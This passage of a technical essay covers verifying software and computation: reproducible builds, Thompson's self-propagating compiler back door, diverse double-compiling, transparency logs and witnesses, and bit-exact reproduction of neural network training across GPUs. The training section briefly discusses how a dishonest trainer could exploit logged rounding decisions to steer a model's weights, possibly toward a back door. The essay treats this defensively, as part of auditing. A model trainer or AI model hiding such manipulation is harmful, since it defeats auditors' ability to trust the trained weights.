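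This comparison would have needed a reproducible build. Otherwise the two files would have differed even without a back door, and the changes it made might have been mistaken for harmless ones, such as a different timestamp. The comparison would also have needed a second builder with access to the source. Customers didn't have the source, but SolarWinds could have run a second build server with different administrators or paid an outside firm to do it. Wheeler suggests that organizations many people trust could check proprietary software this way and publish only the hashes. The check would have failed if the same intruders had controlled both servers. It would also have failed, however many honest builders took part, if the back door had been in the source they received, as it was in the 2024 attack on the compression tool xz.

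### A compiler that hides its own back door

In the SolarWinds case, the second builder would have had an uncompromised compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he had planted a back door in a C compiler whose source code contained no trace of it.

The attack works because developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and build each version with the previous one. Thompson first gave a harmless example. C programmers write \n for a new line, and Thompson wanted to add \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler didn't recognize \v, so he wrote the number 11 in the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. The new compiler recognized \v, so he could replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number 11 no longer appeared in the source, but each new version inherited it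 from the compiler that built it.

A back door can pass from version to version in the same way. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognized the source of the Unix login program and, when compiling it, inserted instructions to accept a second password that he knew. He then added code that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces of code into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete the added code from the source, and the installed compiler would still insert it into every new compiler built from that source.

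To see why rebuilding doesn't reveal this, write c(s, X) for the file that compiler X produces from source s. Let A be the corrupted compiler and s its clean source. Since A adds its hidden code whenever it compiles s,

c(s, A) = A

Suppose two rebuilders each download A, compile s with it and compare their results. Both get A, so their hashes match each other and the official one. Their copies of the login program will also match, because both contain the extra password. An auditor needs a trustworthy copy of F, but both rebuilders have the same corrupted one. The large Nix study has this limitation, because Malka and colleagues took each package's compiler and libraries from the project's official store. A corrupted compiler in that store would have added the same code in 2024 as it did originally.

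Karger and Schell described the idea before Thompson's lecture, in a 1974 security evaluation of the operating system Multics. Thompson credited an Air Force document on Multics that he could no longer identify. According to Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs and also altered the disassembler, which the group could have used to inspect the compiler's instructions. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack, but according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a mistake in the hidden code. If so, this compiler would have failed even a simple rebuild, since c(s, A) was one byte longer than A, though a more careful attacker wouldn't have made that mistake.

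### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that it works and tried it on real compilers.

Let A be the compiler to check and s its declared source. Let p be the source of A's parent, the compiler that is supposed to have produced A, and let T be a different compiler that the auditor has reason to trust. The auditor then does the following:

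1. Repeat the official build of A to make sure that it gives A again. This works like the control in an experiment, because if the ordinary process can't reproduce A, a more complicated one won't either.
2. Compile p with T. The result, c(p, T), is stage 1.
3. Compile s with stage 1. The result, c(s, c(p, T)), is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

The stage 1 file differs from the real parent compiler because T generates different machine instructions. But both are translations of p, so both should behave as p specifies. Similarly, two C compilers will probably produce different translations of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, but both translations will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler, so stage 1 and the real parent should produce the same file from s.

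In the simplest case, a compiler is its own parent and p is the same as s. The table compares A with and without Thompson's back door.

| Step | Honest A | A with the back door |
|---|---|---|
| A compiles s | A | A |
| T compiles s, giving stage 1 | A clean compiler, with different bits from A | A clean compiler, with different bits from A |
| Stage 1 compiles s, giving stage 2 | Identical to A | Different from A |

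The ordinary rebuild in the first row can't distinguish the two. A never runs in the other steps, so its hidden code can't insert itself into the result.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- T, the machines and the comparison tool contain no hidden code that affects this particular job. T can be slow, and can even be malicious toward other programs.
- T understands p as its developers intended, including any nonstandard features of the language that they used.
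- The compiler that p describes is deterministic, and the auditor uses the same options, libraries and other inputs as the original build.
- The auditor has genuine copies of A, p and s.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under his formal version of such assumptions, a match means A corresponds exactly to s. He also proved that a compiler built as declared will match. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but does not show which one.

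In his first trial, Wheeler checked tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger compiler GCC as T, and the files didn't match. After much searching, he found two unintentional bugs in tcc. One made it use a longer form of some instructions than necessary. The other occurred when tcc stored 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes. It never set the last two bytes, so they contained whatever was already in memory. These bytes didn't affect how programs ran, but they changed the hash. Once Wheeler had worked around both bugs, the files were identical.

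Wheeler next took two small Lisp compilers that another researcher had written, one correct and one with a deliberate back door. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source, so an ordinary rebuild would not have exposed the back door. Diverse double-compiling produced a match for the correct compiler but not for the corrupted one. When Wheeler compared the files, he could see that the corrupted compiler checked whether its input was a login program.

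To test the method at industrial scale, Wheeler chose GCC and used Intel's C compiler as T. Intel is a separate company and its compiler was proprietary, so the two compilers were unlikely to share much code, and an attacker would have had to corrupt both. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to reproduce the copy of GCC that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora hadn't kept enough information about how it built the file. Wheeler then compiled his own copy of GCC 3.0.4. The first results didn't match, because the build had written the name of his working directory into the compiler and had copied one library from an earlier stage, although the documentation said it would recompile it. After he fixed both problems, all the bits matched. This was good evidence that the method works on a large compiler, but it didn't show that the GCC on anyone's Fedora machine was clean, because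 Wheeler had tested only his own copy.

He also left the assembler, the linker and the operating system out of the GCC test, and any of these could insert a back door. The method can cover them if the auditor treats them as part of A. But then T and the machine it runs on have to replace all of them, and the auditor needs their source code.

A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. Reading just the latest version isn't always enough. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which a back door appears in the source of one version and is removed from the next. Suppose the source of version 2 of a compiler contains the back door and the source of version 3 doesn't. The developers compile the clean source of version 3 with the corrupted version 2, which inserts the hidden code into the new compiler. Someone who compares the source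 of versions 1 and 3 will see nothing wrong. Diverse double-compiling will still give a match if the auditor uses the source of version 2 as p, because stage 1 will then contain the same back door, so the auditor has to review p as well as s. Wheeler recommends examining every change to the source and repeating the check for each release.

In 2019 developers from the Guix, Nix and Debian distributions together applied Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling (DDC), to Mes, a small C compiler. According to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019), each used a different major version of GCC to build a first copy of Mes, then compiled Mes again with that copy. All three got the same file. Wheeler accepted this as a case of his method in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (2020), but noted that the compilers weren't as diverse as one might like.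 A back door passed from one version of GCC to the next could have been in all three.

### Building everything from 357 bytes

Developers can build a new compiler without relying on any large compiled program, instead of checking an existing one. Every distribution has to start from some compiled tools, because source code can't compile itself. The Guix manual's chapter *The Full-Source Bootstrap* puts the traditional starting set at about 250 MB, including a compiler, a shell and basic utilities. Nobody can realistically inspect that much machine code. Software is bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a compiled file that nobody can build from source.

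The Guix announcement *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the project's developers reduced the starting point to a single 357-byte program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips the comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. Given the text "58", for instance, it writes the byte with that value. The source of hex0 is itself such a text file, with a comment explaining what each instruction does. At 357 bytes, the program is short enough for someone who knows the processor's instruction set to check the source line by line, then confirm that the digits match the program's bytes.

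From there each tool builds a slightly more capable one. hex0 builds a second version of itself and then a series of simple assemblers, which lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for part of the C language. M2-Planet can build Mes, Mes can build tcc, and tcc leads to an old version of GCC. From that version, Guix works up to newer ones and eventually to the rest of its more than 22,000 packages. The developers can read the source at every step, and they never have to trust a large compiler from elsewhere.

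The build uses old versions of GCC because newer ones are harder to start from. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, and building the standard C library has required Python since 2018. The problem is worse for RISC-V, a newer type of processor, because GCC supports it only from version 7.5.0, which already requires C++. Developers therefore had to add RISC-V support to an older version. The 357-byte starting point worked only on Intel-compatible processors when Guix announced it.

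Guix also still needed a 25 MiB compiled program, an interpreter called Guile, to run the build steps. The compiler is no longer derived from Guile, but Guile runs during the build and could alter a file then, much as the intruders' program did at SolarWinds. The operating system's kernel could do the same. Other developers have started from a machine with no operating system and built a kernel along with the tools. *diverse double-compilation* (HW42, 2023), a message to the Bootstrappable Builds mailing list, quotes the developer Andrius Štikonas describing an automated version of this for Intel-compatible processors that begins with a program of about 200 bytes. He acknowledges that users still have to trust the firmware and the hardware.

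Andrius (2023), in *diverse double-compilation*, argued in the same discussion that this makes Wheeler's method unnecessary, because someone who has built a compiler from a trusted start can use it without comparing it with another. That is reasonable for people who do the whole build themselves, but most people download a compiler that somebody else built, and they would still want to know whether it matches its source code. Wheeler also gives a reason not to rely on one trusted compiler for everything: an attacker who corrupts it will corrupt all later versions too. If the auditor uses it only to check a compiler built by other means, the attacker has to corrupt both in a consistent way.

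## Replaying updates in order and detecting missing ones

A machine can end up in the wrong state even if every update to it is genuine. Rebuilding an update from source shows what is in the file, but not which files the operator installed, in what order, or what else happened in between.

Suppose an operator has two updates for the password server. One sets a limit of 10 wrong passwords on every account in the database. The other imports 300 accounts from a company the operator has just bought, whose old system had no limit. If the import comes first, all the accounts end up with a limit. If it comes second, the 300 new accounts have none, and anyone can guess their passwords indefinitely. In either order, both updates finish without an error and their hashes are the same, so an auditor who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

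### The same changes in the same order

In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) designed a method for managing large groups of computers around this problem. They predicted that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is always to make the same changes in the same order on both. Their tool, isconf, keeps a journal of every change since the first installation. An administrator who loses a machine can replay the journal on a new one and needs a backup only for the users' data.

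Traugott and Brown's main argument is that an administration tool runs on the same machine it changes. One update may replace a library that the next update needs, or replace the tool itself. For example, version 2 of cfengine, a program for configuring machines, added new instructions for its configuration files. If a machine gets the new configuration file before the new program, the old program can't carry out the new instructions. Other conflicts are harder to predict. They cite a study of Red Hat Linux packages in which installation order could matter even though the packages declared no dependency on each other.

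Testing every order is impractical, because eight changes can be applied in 40,320 orders, which would take 4.6 years to test at an hour each. Administrators could try to work out which changes don't affect each other, but Traugott and Brown think this costs more than keeping to an order that has already been tested.

They admit that they haven't proved any of this. Their paper offers a thought experiment and their own experience, mostly with their own tool. Mark Burgess, who created cfengine, takes the opposite view. In his slides *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, he lists "ordered sequential control" as a myth and calls it fragile because the result depends on the beginning instead of the end. His objection is reasonable for repairing machines, since a tool that compares important files with their intended contents can fix them without knowing how they went wrong. Such a tool is less useful for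 an audit because it checks only the files that somebody has listed.

Newer declarative systems are a harder test of the prediction. Traugott and Brown doubted that any language could describe a machine's managed files without regard to history, except by stating the complete contents of the disk. NixOS comes close to doing this. The administrator describes the programs and settings the machine should have, and Nix builds them in new directories instead of modifying the installed copies. Two administrators who arrive at the same description, with the same package versions, get the same programs and settings regardless of the order of their edits. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, Kauhaus calls reading Traugott and Brown a career-changing moment and explains his company's move to NixOS.

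So "always" was too strong, at least for programs and settings, though it still looks right for data. NixOS doesn't rebuild the password server's database from the description, so the 300 accounts would have no limit on NixOS either if the import came second. An auditor also can't learn what last month's description was by rebuilding from today's, and so still needs the list of updates.

### Making the list hard to rewrite

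Traugott and Brown advise administrators never to edit or remove a journal entry once machines have received the change, because new machines would then differ from old ones. They suggest adding a correction at the end instead. They also recommend recording exact version numbers. They repeatedly found that the same list of package names built a working machine one month but not a few weeks later, because the public servers by then offered newer versions.

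An auditor can't rely on the operator to follow the rule about editing, but a hash chain makes violations visible. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If the operator changes entry 3, its hash changes, so entry 4 has to change too, and so on to the end. An auditor who has kept the latest hash will notice. (If nobody outside has kept one, the operator can recompute the whole chain.)

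The drawback is that checking one old entry against the latest hash requires going through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify a public log that uses a Merkle tree to record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. They note that the method would work for any kind of data.

### A log with eight entries

The entries are numbered 0 to 7, and h(4–5) is the hash that covers entries 4 and 5. The level of the Merkle tree just above the entries has h(0–1), h(2–3), h(4–5) and h(6–7), the next level has h(0–3) and h(4–7), and the root is h(0–7).

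An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It works like the proof for record 9 in the earlier tree of 16 records. For entry 5, the operator sends h(4), h(6–7) and h(0–3), and the auditor combines the hash of entry 5 with each of them in that order to recompute the root.

The order within each pair matters. If entries 4 and 5 are the password limit and the import of accounts, swapping them changes h(4–5) and therefore the root, so the log fixes their order.

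A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h(0–3) and h(4–5). Now that the log has eight entries, the operator sends h(0–3), h(4–5) and h(6–7). The auditor combines the first two to recompute the old root. To get the new root, the auditor combines h(4–5) with h(6–7), then combines h(0–3) with the result. If both roots are right, the first six entries haven't changed. If the operator had altered entry 3, h(0–3) would be different, and no single value would give both roots.

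These proofs stay small as the log grows. A million entries is slightly less than 2 to the power of 20, so an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes. Laurie and colleagues give a limit for consistency proofs that, for a log of this size, is 21 hashes, or less than 700 bytes with 32-byte hashes.

### Showing different people different logs

An operator could keep two logs, showing one to an intended victim and the other to everyone else. Entry 5 could be an update with a back door in the victim's log and a harmless update in the other. Each log would pass all of its own proofs. Two copies of one log at the same length must have the same root, so the victim and the auditor could expose this split view by comparing roots, but they may never be in contact. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that users therefore have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

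Independent witnesses reduce the need for that trust. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds them to a small service for looking up people's encryption keys. A witness is a server that stores the last root it signed for a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the proof is valid. Users reject any root without enough witness signatures. Witnesses store very little and never read the entries, so organizations can afford to run them without charging.

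In Valsorda's example, users of a keyserver require signatures from two of three witnesses. He writes that a split view is then possible only if a quorum of witnesses colludes with the operator, but here one dishonest witness is enough. It can sign one version of the log with the second witness and another version with the third. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, which runs the keyserver, so Geomys could do this without outside help. The keyserver is a demonstration, and anyone who compared the roots signed by the other two witnesses would see the difference. Still, before relying on a set of witnesses, an auditor should work out how many would have to be dishonest for a split view to be possible.

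If there are n witnesses and users require t signatures, any two groups of signers share at least 2t − n members. To rule out a split view, this overlap must be larger than the number of dishonest witnesses. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), a design for secure software updates, meets this condition by requiring at least 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures to withstand f dishonest witnesses. With four witnesses and three signatures, any two groups share at least two witnesses. If only one of the four is dishonest, at least one shared witness is honest and will not sign two conflicting versions.

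The witnesses also need different owners. According to Transparency.dev, a site for developers of these logs, a single team at Google was responsible for all of ArmoredWitness, an early network of witness devices. More devices from the same team would have made that network more reliable but no more independent.

### Old versions and withheld updates

As Valsorda points out, an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log but not that it is the latest one. An attacker who controls a download server can offer last year's version of a program. That version has a valid signature, matches its source and is in the log, but it has a security hole that the developers have since fixed.

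The Update Framework, a specification for secure update systems, defines a rollback attack as one in which an attacker tricks a machine into installing software older than the version it already had on record. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same outdated information, so the machine never detects new updates.

The framework's main defenses are version numbers and expiry dates in signed files. A machine stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower, which stops a rollback. It also rejects expired information, and an attacker without the signing key can't produce a fresh copy, so the machine can detect a freeze once the old file expires. VMware describes a test to make sure that the rollback check still uses the last version number after the file containing it has expired. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the expiry date and then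 roll the machine back.

A machine that remembers version numbers is also open to what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, in which someone sets the version number far too high and the machine then rejects genuine updates as rollbacks. To fix this, the publisher replaces the signing keys, and machines then discard their stored version numbers. Bugs in the checking software can also block updates. *CVE-2025-2888* (2025) describes a flaw in tough, a library that implements the framework. After a rollback, tough stored the wrong timestamp information, and the next update failed until someone cleared the stored copy.

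None of this can force an update through, because someone who controls a machine's connection can always block it. The specification guarantees only that the failure will be noticed. Auditors can also be victims of a freeze. The first version of Valsorda's tool for reading his log didn't check how recent the root was, so the keyserver could have hidden new entries by sending an old root. He later recommended checking the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures.

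These defenses protect a machine from a dishonest server, but not customers from a dishonest operator. An operator who wants to run a vulnerable old version for a week can erase the stored version number and install the old version by hand. The publisher's log won't show this, because it lists releases, not installations. An auditor of the password server needs a separate log of what the operator installed on it.

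### A signed chain of verified builds

CHAINIAC combines the rebuilding of software with a log and witnesses. A release goes through these steps:

1. The developers review the source code, and a minimum number of them sign the release.
2. Independent build verifiers compile the source and check that they get the developers' file.
3. The witnesses check the developers' signatures. They also check that the release contains the hash of the previous one, and that no other release claims the same predecessor.
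4. The witnesses jointly produce one compact signature, and the release goes into the public chain.

A user's machine then has to check only the joint signature. Nikitin and colleagues also link the releases forward, so that a machine that has been off for a year can catch up without checking every release. The forward links are signatures that are added later, because nobody can compute the hash of a release that doesn't exist yet. If the links span one, two and four releases, a machine with release 0 can reach release 8 through release 4, checking two links instead of eight. The witnesses also sign a timestamp at least every hour, which exposes freezes.

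In tests on Debian packages, adding a release cost each witness between 5 and 30 minutes of processor time, nearly all of it for the rebuild. Signing a snapshot of a whole repository of 52,000 packages took about 20 seconds, and users had to download 16% more data to check for updates. (The researchers simulated many witnesses on one computer and estimated the build times for large groups from a group of four.)

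Exact rebuilding was the weak point. When rebuilt, 20 of 127 packages had a different hash from the one Debian had published, including 8 of the 27 that every Debian system requires. CHAINIAC's verifiers would have had to reject those releases, although the causes were probably harmless.

A back door in the source would still get through if the developers approved it. But the attacker would have to publish it to everyone, and the source would stay available for anyone to examine. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to compromise one customer quietly.

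### Public logs of released software

Hof and Carle built a similar log for APT, Debian's package manager, in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017). The log uses reproducible builds to tie each package to its source, makes sure the source is available, and identifies the maintainer responsible.

The programming language Go has a simpler log in everyday use. Google records the name, version and hash of every module (a package of reusable code) that its download service comes across, and Go's download command checks an inclusion proof for each module it fetches. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a 2026 slide deck on such logs, says readers of a log of program files should check that the list doesn't change over time and that the same name and version never appear with two different hashes.

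Google now also logs its own Android apps, starting with production versions released after May 1, 2026. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* notes that apps Google last updated before that date are missing from the log. Google calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and the log a "certificate of intent" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). If an attacker used a stolen signing key to send one person an altered app, the signature would be valid but the log would have no matching entry.

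Unlike Hof and Carle's log, this one doesn't let outsiders check whether an app matches its source, because much of the source isn't public. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack either, because SolarWinds intended to release that update and would have logged it with the back door included.

### Replaying a blockchain from its first block

Blockchains are the largest working example of replaying a full history. Bitcoin's list of transactions goes back to January 2009. A full node is a computer that downloads the whole list, applies the transactions in order and works out which coins are still unspent. If two payments spend the same coin, the node accepts the first and rejects the second, so nodes must use the same order to agree on which coins are unspent. On Ethereum, transactions can run small programs, and each block contains a hash of the state that should result. A node executes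 the block and rejects it if the resulting state has a different hash. Thousands of computers with different owners do this continually.

The nodes agree because Ethereum's designers excluded nondeterministic inputs. A program on Ethereum can't read the computer's clock or fetch a web page. If it needs the time, it uses the time written in the block, which is the same for every node.

The nodes also have to run equivalent software. In March 2013, Bitcoin nodes running a new version with a different database accepted a large block that many older nodes rejected, because the older database could not handle so many changes at once. The network split into two histories for several hours, until enough miners (the operators who add blocks) went back to the older version. The split happened without anyone cheating, because the two versions processed the same transactions differently.

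Many nodes don't replay everything. Bitcoin's main program normally skips the signature checks for old blocks, and an Ethereum node can download a recent state instead of computing it from the beginning. Nikitin and colleagues write that ordinary users can either follow the full timeline or trust somebody else's full node.

Blockchains also have an advantage over most systems, because a change made outside the list has no effect on anyone else. A coin exists only because the list records it. If someone edits the database on their own node to give themselves 99 coins, every other node will reject any attempt to spend them.

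### Changes that nobody entered

On the password server, by contrast, a change takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. The log protects only the changes somebody entered, so consistency proofs and witnesses can't reveal a missing one. If an administrator raises the lockout limit to 99 between entries 5 and 6 and restores it the next day without logging either change, every proof is still valid and honest witnesses still sign every root.

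Operators can make such changes harder by having machines reject anything that isn't in the log. Laurie and colleagues hope that browsers will eventually reject unlogged certificates, which would effectively force issuers to log them all. Go's download command already does this for modules. But the check covers only updates that go through the official updater, and an administrator can edit a setting directly or switch the check off.

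Traugott and Brown recommend treating any unexplained difference between a machine and its journal as a security breach, by finding the cause and rebuilding the machine. This helps here only if somebody compares the machine with its journal before the administrator restores the old limit.

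## Making training give the same bits on different machines

Thousands of Ethereum nodes can compute the same state, down to the last bit, partly because they use whole numbers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking outsourced training, points out that Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. Neural network training mostly uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and so rounds most results. Two runs with the same data and random seed can round differently and end with different weights, even when both are carried out honestly.

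In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU). They used the same software version, data order and random seed, and switched on the software's deterministic settings. Each type of GPU reproduced its own results, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on.

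The gap can be larger with low-precision numbers. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and again on an NVIDIA GPU, using 4-bit numbers and each manufacturer's own multiplication software. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, differed between the two runs from the first step onward, typically by about 1% and at most by 20%.

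### Why the order of additions matters

A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits and can't exceed 65,504. Near that limit, neighboring numbers are 32 apart. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give an example with three such numbers:

- (65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

In the second sum, −65504 + 1 should give −65503. The format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65504 and the 1 is lost. The result can therefore depend on how the computer groups the numbers, which means that addition with rounding is not associative.

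The paper also gives an example from real hardware. An A100 GPU and an L40S GPU each multiply the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the list (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), element by element, and add the four products. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returns 0.0020 and the L40S returns 0.

Both GPUs can add 16-bit products in a 32-bit format, but even there, numbers near 65,504 are about 0.004 apart. The result depends on what happens to the two small products:

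- If the two large products cancel first, both small ones survive and the sum is 0.002.
- If the GPU adds from left to right, it loses the first 0.001 next to 65,504 but keeps the second, and the sum is 0.001.
- If it lines up all four products with the largest and cuts off the digits that don't fit, it loses both small ones and the sum is 0.

Badash and colleagues don't explain why the two GPUs disagreed. They later found that the L40S's generation adds numbers the same way as the A100's. As they describe it, this method should give 0 if all four products go into one group. Perhaps the software arranged the products differently on the two machines.

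Multiplying two matrices takes many sums like this one, often with thousands of terms each. A difference in one bit can spread to the rest of the model as training continues.

### What changes the result

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. To save time, it splits a long sum among the GPU's cores and then combines the partial sums. A GPU with more cores may split the sum differently. The order of the additions also changes if the provider spreads the model over four GPUs instead of two. When Rhyner and colleagues made this switch in an untrained copy of their setup, some of the model's predicted words changed, 18 times as many with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

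(The model was the ready-made Qwen3-8B, which they had not yet trained any further.)

Some kernels add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, even on one machine. In the earlier example of a shared counter, two threads each added 1 to 7 and one of the additions was lost. An atomic addition prevents this by making each thread finish its update before the next one starts, but the threads still take their turns in whatever order they arrive. That order doesn't affect a total of whole numbers, but it can change the last bits when the threads are adding floating-point partial sums. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, a 2026 paper, avoids atomic additions by always splitting a sum of a given length in the same places and adding the pieces from first to last.

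Software libraries also have several kernels for the same operation. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which kernel is used depends on the matrix sizes, the number type and the library version. A larger batch makes the matrices larger, so it can change the order of additions for every example in the batch.

Other differences come from single operations:

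- **Fused multiply-add.** Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third with only one rounding at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and works out 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate steps, it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0. With a fused step, it gets 0.0001. Two compilers may make different choices here for the same source code.
- **Subnormal numbers.** The 16-bit numbers closest to zero, below about 0.00006, have fewer significant digits than the rest. Some hardware treats them as zero. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix circuits keep them, but that products of these numbers have reduced precision.
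- **Mathematical functions.** The standards don't require functions such as exp and tanh to return the closest possible number, so different libraries can disagree, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes.
- **Random numbers.** Training uses them to shuffle the data and, in a technique called dropout, to switch off random parts of the network. A seed should make them repeatable. But Srivastava and colleagues found that one of PyTorch's random number functions gave varying results for long inputs even with the same seed, and they had to write their own dropout.

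Fixing the seeds is easy. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, treats this as a separate goal from getting identical bits. The other differences are harder to remove.

### Using the same hardware and deterministic kernels

If the auditor has the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, both can use deterministic kernels, which avoid atomic additions and always add in the same order. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps this way on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. In their full-length runs, the deterministic kernels changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points.

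The kernels made each step 13% to 77% slower, depending on the model and the length of the training texts. For a model with 7 billion weights, the slowdown was 13% with texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and 50% with 2,048. It probably grew because attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, takes up more of the step as texts get longer. Rhyner and colleagues note that kernels often use atomic additions to calculate how to adjust the weights in attention. Hashing and committing to the state added less than 1%, so nearly all of the slowdown came from determinism.

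Better software may reduce this overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of only 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, though that figure is for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

### Fixing the order on every machine

Two kernels can both be deterministic and still give different results, because each has its own fixed order of operations. Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs use the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products, so RepOps computes many entries at once but adds the products within each entry one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh.

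Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took 126% longer on a larger A100. DistilBERT, which has only 66 million weights, took 312% longer to train on an A100. Small models suffer more because they have fewer entries to compute at once. (For large matrix multiplications alone, the paper gives several figures, from under 30% to as much as 70%.)

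The baseline for these figures is PyTorch with NVIDIA's optimized kernels, using 32-bit numbers. Most large models are trained with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which are faster, so the slowdown compared with normal practice is greater. Donaghy and colleagues report that matrix multiplications in a later version of RepOps, which also runs on ordinary processors and Apple GPUs, are several times slower than standard 16-bit ones.

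The version that Arun and colleagues tested worked with one GPU per run and relied on every GPU rounding each operation the same way. GPUs generally do this for 32-bit numbers, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently. AMD and NVIDIA GPUs can therefore produce different results even if they add in the same order.

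*RepDL*, an earlier library from Microsoft, combines a fixed order of operations with correct rounding, which means that each operation returns the representable number closest to the exact answer. A rule for ties leaves only one such number, so two machines that follow these rules must get the same result.

Engineers also need to know when they can replace a kernel with a faster one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a checker that determines whether two compiled kernels are bitwise equivalent. Engineers can then limit a search for the fastest kernel to those that won't change the result.

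### Recording which way the provider rounded

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues instead let the GPUs add numbers in different orders. The trainer and the auditor both computed with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer of the network. The researchers expected the differences between the GPUs' results to affect only the extra digits, which the rounding would remove.

This fails when a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.4999 while the auditor gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2, but the auditor would round to 3. The trainer therefore logs "down", and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2. The trainer logs a direction only for results far enough from the rounded value, because copying the direction for closer results can cause a mismatch. For example, if the trainer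 gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1.

With these logs, all pairs of the three GPU types produced identical weights for a small image model and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 MB per step. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones.

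Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the disagreements will stay within the extra digits, and that computing in higher precision loses the efficiency of low-precision numbers. A dishonest trainer could also exploit the logs. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU and finds n results where the auditor will follow the log can choose among 2ⁿ combinations of rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert a back door of the trainer's choice, since every combination still uses the declared data and settings. They leave open what else a trainer could achieve this way.

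### Imitating the provider's GPU on another processor

Badash and colleagues leave the provider's training unchanged and make the auditor do the extra work. Their software, Hawkeye, runs on an ordinary processor and imitates NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how these circuits add and round, so the researchers worked it out by experiment.

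To find the order of additions, the researchers gave the circuit 16 products and a running total, with very large numbers that cancel each other in one group and tiny numbers everywhere else. If the circuit adds that group by itself first, the large numbers cancel before the tiny ones are added, so the tiny ones aren't lost. By trying all possible groups, the researchers found that the A100's generation adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight. Hopper, the next generation for data centers, adds all 16 products and the running total together and keeps one more bit. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

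Hawkeye's results matched those of the real GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 blocks. It took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and a model needs a great many such multiplications. The researchers consider this speed acceptable because an auditor has to repeat a computation only once, but it would be realistic to check only short stretches of a large training run this way.

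Badash and colleagues haven't yet built Hawkeye into a whole model, and they leave attention, among other operations, to future work. The auditor would also need to know the order in which the provider's software combined the blocks, which the circuit doesn't determine. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports reconstructing this order from the outside for NVIDIA's closed-source multiplication library.

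### Avoiding rounding with exact sums

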